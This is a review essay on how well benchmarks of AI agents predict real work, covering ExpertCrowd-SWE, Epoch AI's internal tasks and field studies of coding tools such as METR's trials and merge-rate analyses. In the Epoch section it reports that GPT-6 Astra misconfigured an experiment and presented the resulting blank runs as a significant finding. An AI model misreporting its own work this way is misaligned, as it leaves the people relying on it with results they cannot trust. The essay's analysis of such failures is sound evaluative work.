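OpenAI's GDPval is broader still. OpenAI chose industries by their share of US economic output, had experienced professionals write tasks from their own work, and had other professionals compare the models' results with a human's. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that graders usually judged GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 better than humans at software development.

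The GDPval results came out weeks before the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent matched professionals on 2.5% of projects. Both benchmarks use professional work and human judges, so breadth alone doesn't determine a benchmark's difficulty. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include far more design and video. GDPval also gives models a lot of help. Transformer notes that models did well when a task came with a brief, a dataset and clear requirements, and less well in occupations that depend on long-term relationships, judgement calls or working out what a client really wants.

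In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much it helps agents to have an expert pick out the relevant files. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records, with names and details changed, and two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events there. Agents attempted each task once with the files an expert had picked, typically about nine, and once with every file that an employee in that job could see, which was 775 files for some roles.

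The agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when given only the files the experts had selected, and 68.0% when given all the files. They had read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of the criteria with the experts' selection and 72.8% with all the files. When they had read the evidence, they met about the same share of the criteria (82.7% and 84.2%), so nearly all the difference came from finding it. The experiment is small, and the 95% interval for the 8.7-point drop runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points. On one task, agents did worse with the experts' selection.

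Much larger and messier collections of files may be harder still. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks in which agents must sort through thousands of untidy files and balance people's competing demands. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval is too broad. They think choosing subjects by their share of the economy is a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own benchmark of 206 tasks leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields like chip design, law and biology, where they expect the best models to be worth their price. That choice is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but a measure of how much of all paid work agents can do has to include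 government and real estate.

### Harder software tasks from working engineers

Broader benchmarks usually change the subject as well as the difficulty, but *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) keeps to software and makes the tasks larger. Engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance specialists, wrote 100 change requests for projects they knew well. They could not reuse a bug already fixed in public, so the solutions were not online for a model to memorise. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical human solution changes 471 lines, compared with an average of about 13 in SWE-bench Verified.

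The engineers also wrote the graders. Most tasks have several criteria with different weights, and two further rules stop an agent from collecting points for work that a maintainer would refuse:

- If the agent fails a *blocker*, its score can't rise above a cap such as 0.60, whereas FrontierCode would give it zero.
- If it fails a *gate*, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, it scores zero.

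An agent that met criteria worth 0.9 but missed a blocker would score 0.60 under that cap. If it had also edited a protected test, it would score 0. About one attempt in ten lost credit under these rules.

Vrdoljak and colleagues took precautions in ExpertCrowd-SWE against the faults that audits had found in SWE-bench. Every grader must give the human solution full marks and the unchanged project none. For 35 tasks, the engineers supplied a different valid solution that the grader must accept, and for 30 they supplied a cheat that it must reject. SWE-bench's filters made a check similar to the first, requiring at least one test to fail before the human fix and pass after it, but they included no alternative solutions or cheats. Even the extra checks don't prove that ExpertCrowd-SWE's graders accept every valid solution.

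Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46.5%, and the other four models scored between 32% and 40%. These scores are averages of partial credit. Opus 5.5 earned full credit on only 26.6% of its attempts. A typical task has ten criteria, and if Opus 5.5 had an independent 67% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about 2% of the time. Its actual rate is much higher because its mistakes are concentrated in some attempts, while it meets every criterion in others.

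The scores are low partly because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final 100 tasks for being difficult for leading models. Suppose engineers write 200 tasks and an agent can do 120 of them, or 60%. If the designers then discard 100 of the tasks it can do, the agent scores 20% on the rest, though it is no less capable. A software team could therefore probably hand over more than 26.6% of its ordinary requests, but the selected tasks can't show how much more.

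Vrdoljak and colleagues also discarded and reran attempts that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5, which raised some scores. An employer would count an agent that never finishes as having failed. Scoring those 27 attempts as zero would lower Opus 5.5's score to about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra's. Its original lead over GPT-6 Astra was too small to be statistically significant.

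### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI extended its three-task trial into a larger test. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders judged the work by the standard they would apply to an employee.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the items on the graders' lists. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a 65% score is still a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. The missing items may also be the hardest ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employee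 who made that mistake might have done most of the steps correctly, but the result would still be useless.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November round of tests on newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level expected of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

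The October finding that models could do none of the tasks makes them look less capable than they are. Before publishing the results, Epoch AI removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will always fail all the tasks that remain.

### Do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

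If agents that are better at one thing are usually better at everything, a narrow benchmark can show which model is best even when its tasks look nothing like the buyer's work. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index depends on this idea because it combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model, which makes sense only if a common factor affects most of the scores.

There is good evidence for such a factor when the models' overall scores are far apart. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when o1-mini scored about 137. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. If these scales are comparable, the gap between its mathematics and software scores equals about five months of progress, and its overall lead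 over o1-mini equals about two years. Almost any unsaturated benchmark will rank GPT-6 Astra above o1-mini. The cause is less certain, because scores could also rise together if developers train for many kinds of test at once.

Someone choosing a model today has a harder problem, since the candidates are all recent and all strong. Two models that Epoch AI's overall index put within two points of each other illustrate this:

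| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, overall | 164 | 166 |
| Epoch AI's index, software only | 167 | 164 |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 46.5% | 63.7% |
| Epoch AI's own work, October 2026 | 65% | 65% |

Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead on the software index, GPT-6 Astra is far ahead on ExpertCrowd-SWE, and the two tied on Epoch AI's own work. The 17-point gap on ExpertCrowd-SWE (95% interval 11.8 to 22.1 points) is too large to attribute to the choice of tasks, although the two models used different tools.

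Results from two coding benchmarks can differ almost as much. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 score within 0.9 points of each other. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models are spread over 34.8 points. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra take the top two places on both benchmarks, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drops from third on DeepSWE to sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

Epoch AI's November test supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied on its index but differed by 17 points on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The test is small, so the gap is only weak evidence of a serious failure in the index. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra varied so much from task to task that a set of 11 such tasks would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. If Epoch AI's tasks vary as much, and November's set was about the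 size of October's, luck in the choice of tasks could just about explain the whole gap. October's exact tie is equally weak evidence that the index works.

So narrow benchmarks rank models from different generations fairly well, but are unreliable for ranking models within the same generation. Ranking models is also easier than predicting how much work they can do. In Hua and Lian's experiment, the three agents finished in the same order whether or not an expert had chosen their files, but every agent scored lower without that help. Either version would have identified the best agent, but the scores with chosen files would have overstated how much that agent could do alone.

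SWE-bench scores don't seem to have the stable relation to performance on real work that forecasting would require. In 2025, a score of about 75% on Verified corresponded to an automation rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. By mid-2026, a score of about 95% corresponded to a rate of 16.1%. The rate has since reached 41.3%, but Verified scores were already too close to 100% to reflect much of that increase. Fable 5.2 has scored 93.0% on SWE-bench Pro and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, but it has not fully met the employee standard on any of Epoch AI's tasks.

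### What the broader tests still leave out

None of these benchmarks is a representative sample of what people do at work, weighted by time spent. The Remote Labor Index covers work that clients buy from freelancers, ExpertCrowd-SWE covers difficult programming, and Epoch AI's test covers one research organisation. Among the benchmarks with simulated coworkers, TheAgentCompany has the widest mix of office roles, but Xu and colleagues favoured tasks with clear goals that a program could check. They left out creative work such as thinking up a product or designing a large system.

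The instructions are also still clearer than many real ones. Xu and colleagues wrote TheAgentCompany's tasks so that a person wouldn't need to ask whoever assigned them for clarification. ExpertCrowd-SWE excludes tasks that are hard because information is missing, and its agents work offline with nobody to ask. The simulated colleagues in TheAgentCompany partly address this, but a language model playing a finance director is likely to answer more quickly and patiently than a real one.

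It is also hard to tell what score an ordinary employee would get, because Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to test people on their tasks. A perfect score is probably too high a standard, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. Without a human comparison, an agent that scores 70% could be far behind a competent employee or nearly level with one.

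Finally, benchmark scores don't include the time other people spend checking and correcting the agent's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that partly correct work can still be helpful, but that somebody has to find and fix each mistake. Two flawed drafts of a report could both score 65% and still differ in how much time they save. If checking a draft takes 20 minutes and writing the report from scratch takes an hour, the draft may be worth having. But a draft may take more time than it saves if the checker has to redo the analysis to discover that 22% of the runs were blank.

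## Studies of AI tools in everyday software work

Field studies measure people doing their own work with AI tools, so the results include the time spent instructing an agent and fixing its output. Most of the detailed studies are about software, so they are far more relevant to SWE-bench than to MiniWoB++.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip for each issue to decide whether the developer could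 use AI.

The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average. On issues randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
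| Developers' forecast before starting | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The confidence interval for the increase in task time runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. But the developers still believed after the trial that AI had saved them time, which is a good reason to distrust self-reported gains elsewhere.

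The coin flip makes this good evidence that AI caused the slowdown. Developers described each issue before the flip, so only chance could make one group of issues easier than the other. Issues done with AI took 34% longer on average, but the developers' forecasts suggest that these issues were, by chance, slightly harder. Adjusting for those forecasts reduces the difference to 19%.

Leading models could resolve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified at the time. That sounds hard to square with a slowdown, but a success rate isn't a time saving. Suppose a task takes a developer *T* minutes alone, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes *c* minutes. If the result is usable with probability *p*, and the developer otherwise starts again, then

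average time with the agent = *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

The agent saves time only if *c* is less than *pT*. For a two-hour task and a 50% success rate, the developer has to spend less than an hour instructing the agent and checking its work. If maintainers would merge only half of the patches that pass the tests, as METR's later review suggests, the limit falls to about 30 minutes. This calculation gives only a rough picture of the trial, because the developers mostly worked alongside the AI instead of handing over whole tasks.

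METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of the tools and knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, with developers accepting less than 44% of its suggestions.

An agent that fixes a Django bug adds the same amount to its resolve rate whether the fix saves a newcomer a day or a maintainer ten minutes. The developers in METR's study resembled the maintainer, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from them. They say their results are consistent with large gains from AI tools on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

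### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

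Most of AI's benefit can go unmeasured if developers withhold tasks from a trial. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on seven one-hour tasks and 80% on three other one-hour tasks. It saves 31% over all ten, but if developers withhold the three, the measured saving is 10%. Timing tasks had also become difficult because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown therefore describes experts using tools from the first half of 2025 on code they knew well. It shouldn't be quoted as the effect of AI on programming at the end of 2026.

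Surveys avoid the problem of finding people willing to work without AI, but they depend on self-reports. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For March 2025, respondents estimated that they had produced 1.3 times as much value with AI, although METR's trial was measuring a slowdown that month. The survey and the trial had mostly different participants, and value isn't the same as speed, so both results could be right. Still, METR's staff, who presumably knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

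### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

The average active developer more than doubled their monthly pull requests, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

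To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as pressure from the target. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times the old level as use accumulated.

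The comparison also excludes any benefit of AI that reached everyone at once, such as automated code review. He and colleagues therefore place the total effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times and cannot narrow the range further. Even the lower figure is less certain than a trial result, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Heavy users' output roughly tripled, while light users gained nothing. The tools may have caused this difference, or more productive developers may have found more uses for them.

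People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target based on the number of pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The additional pull requests included proportionally more features and bug fixes. But He and colleagues couldn't measure how much the added code accomplished.

At the company studied, starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. SWE-bench's tasks come from mature projects, so an employer who relies on high scores might expect the largest gains in older code, where this company gained least. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

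### Where the extra code goes

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

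The steady reversal rate is less reassuring because a team reverses a change only after somebody notices a fault, and people were now reading less of the code. He and colleagues take the figures as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not as proof that quality held up.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately.

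The table shows developers' average output after they had adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, and releases rose by 30%. Developers chose to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues checked that adopters and their matches had followed similar paths before adoption, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. These checks make it more plausible that the AI tools caused the increases, but they can't replace random assignment.

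Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that people still do much of the work between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while a very high one would mean that either could replace the other. For a simplified stage in which code (*A*) and human effort (*H*) both start at 1 and have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

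output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but output has a ceiling with any weights, as long as the stage needs some human effort.

Review is one such stage, and coordination can have the same effect. A feature that an agent finishes on Monday may have to wait until Thursday for a design decision or another team's part of the work. SWE-bench tests agents on work that comes before review and coordination, near the point where the measured gains are largest.

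Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck inside companies. They studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents increased pull requests by 23%, but the number of issues that firms resolved and deployed did not rise significantly. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The issues don't seem to have become larger, so growth in their size probably isn't hiding a real increase in output.

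Chen and Stratton also examined employment, which few studies of coding tools do, and found no significant effect of agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' whole workforce, but for engineers alone they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so substantial losses of engineering jobs remain possible. Their method assumes that early and late adopters would have developed alike without agents. They argue that the timing of adoption often depended on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took, which has little to do with a firm's growth.

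Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose overall across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Either way, a programmer who builds twice as many apps hasn't necessarily produced twice as much software that people want.

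### How often public projects merge agents' changes

Maintainers of public projects now judge agents' pull requests as part of their ordinary work, whereas METR's reviewers did so only as an experiment. Many of the large studies use AIDev, a collection of 932,791 GitHub pull requests, according to *VeeReview* (2026). These studies report widely varying merge rates despite sharing this source.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that 77% of 9,428 agent pull requests in popular Python projects up to November 2025 were successful. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which covers projects with at least 500 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks), the figure is 61% of 11,048 pull requests. For bug fixes alone, *VeeReview* cites a 46% rejection rate, which implies that maintainers merged about 54%.

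The 77% depends heavily on one agent:

| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

Without Codex, the average falls to about 55%. People choose which tasks to give each agent, so the table is not a ranking of ability. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that maintainers generally merged work on narrow, well-defined tasks more often than work that required a broad understanding of the project.

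Suppose maintainers merge 90% of an agent's documentation edits and 50% of its new features. A team that uses it for four documentation edits per feature will see a merge rate of 82%, while a team with the opposite mix will see 58%. An improved agent could have a lower merge rate than its predecessor if people trusted it with harder work. Tools also differ in when they open a pull request. If users see drafts first and throw away the bad ones, the merge rate excludes those failures.

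Comparisons with human contributors have the same difficulty. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study by Watanabe and colleagues, in which maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human ones from the same authors and projects. Holding the author constant matters a lot, because *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the submitter's characteristics had the strongest association with merging across 40,214 pull requests. But the same person may still give Claude Code different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

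According to *Merged, Not Measured*, Watanabe and colleagues found that nearly half of the merged Claude Code pull requests needed human revision first, so a merge doesn't mean that the agent succeeded alone. SWE-bench, by contrast, gives no credit for a patch that needs one more correction. A rejection doesn't always mean that the code was bad, since some pull requests duplicate other work or are closed because nobody reviewed them.

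Maintainers have also become less likely to merge agents' pull requests without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the rate fell from over 50% in the earliest months to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% rate for humans' pull requests. Early merge rates may therefore reflect lax checking more than good code.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of 37,623 pull requests, found that projects reversed 6.1% of Codex's merged changes, about half the rate for human changes. This is somewhat encouraging, but easier tasks could also explain the difference.

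### Agents that operate web pages

There is little field evidence on agents that operate web pages in offices. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reports that people use Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations, but its usage data don't show how much work Comet completes. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), Shome, Krishnan and Das watched 31 people try typical tasks with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The agents generally impressed the participants, but often didn't work as the participants expected and were poor at collaborating. This was a usability test, so it can't show whether the agents would save an office time.

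In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave a randomly chosen half of 7,137 office workers six months' access to an AI assistant built into email and other applications. A similar trial is feasible for web agents, which click through websites on their own. Until someone runs one, there will be no such results from real work to compare with MiniWoB++ scores.

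### Why none of these studies tests a benchmark's predictions

Between METR's first trial and April 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from roughly 50% to 93.9%, and the measured effects of AI went from a slowdown to a large increase in pull requests. The two trends are consistent, but the studies also differed in their developers, projects and measures of output.

To test whether a benchmark score predicts gains at work, researchers would need to randomly assign models with different scores to similar workers, then check whether higher scores bring larger gains. METR's trials instead compared work done with AI to work done without it. The studies of companies and GitHub developers compared people before and after they adopted AI tools, and the merge-rate studies compared agents doing different work.

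He and colleagues checked whether AI users' lead over non-users grew after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They found no clear increase after any release, but only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last one, too few for a precise comparison. Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effects of AI tools followed the timing of major model launches. However, a launch can change a model's speed, price and surrounding software as well as its scores on dozens of benchmarks.

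The closest to a direct test is a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

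Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference on that task to the newer model. But with only two models, every benchmark on which Fable 5 beats Opus 4.6 predicts the result equally well, whether it tests fixing Django bugs or solving chess puzzles. Determining which benchmarks are better predictors would require many more models, including some that do well on SWE-bench and badly on other tests.
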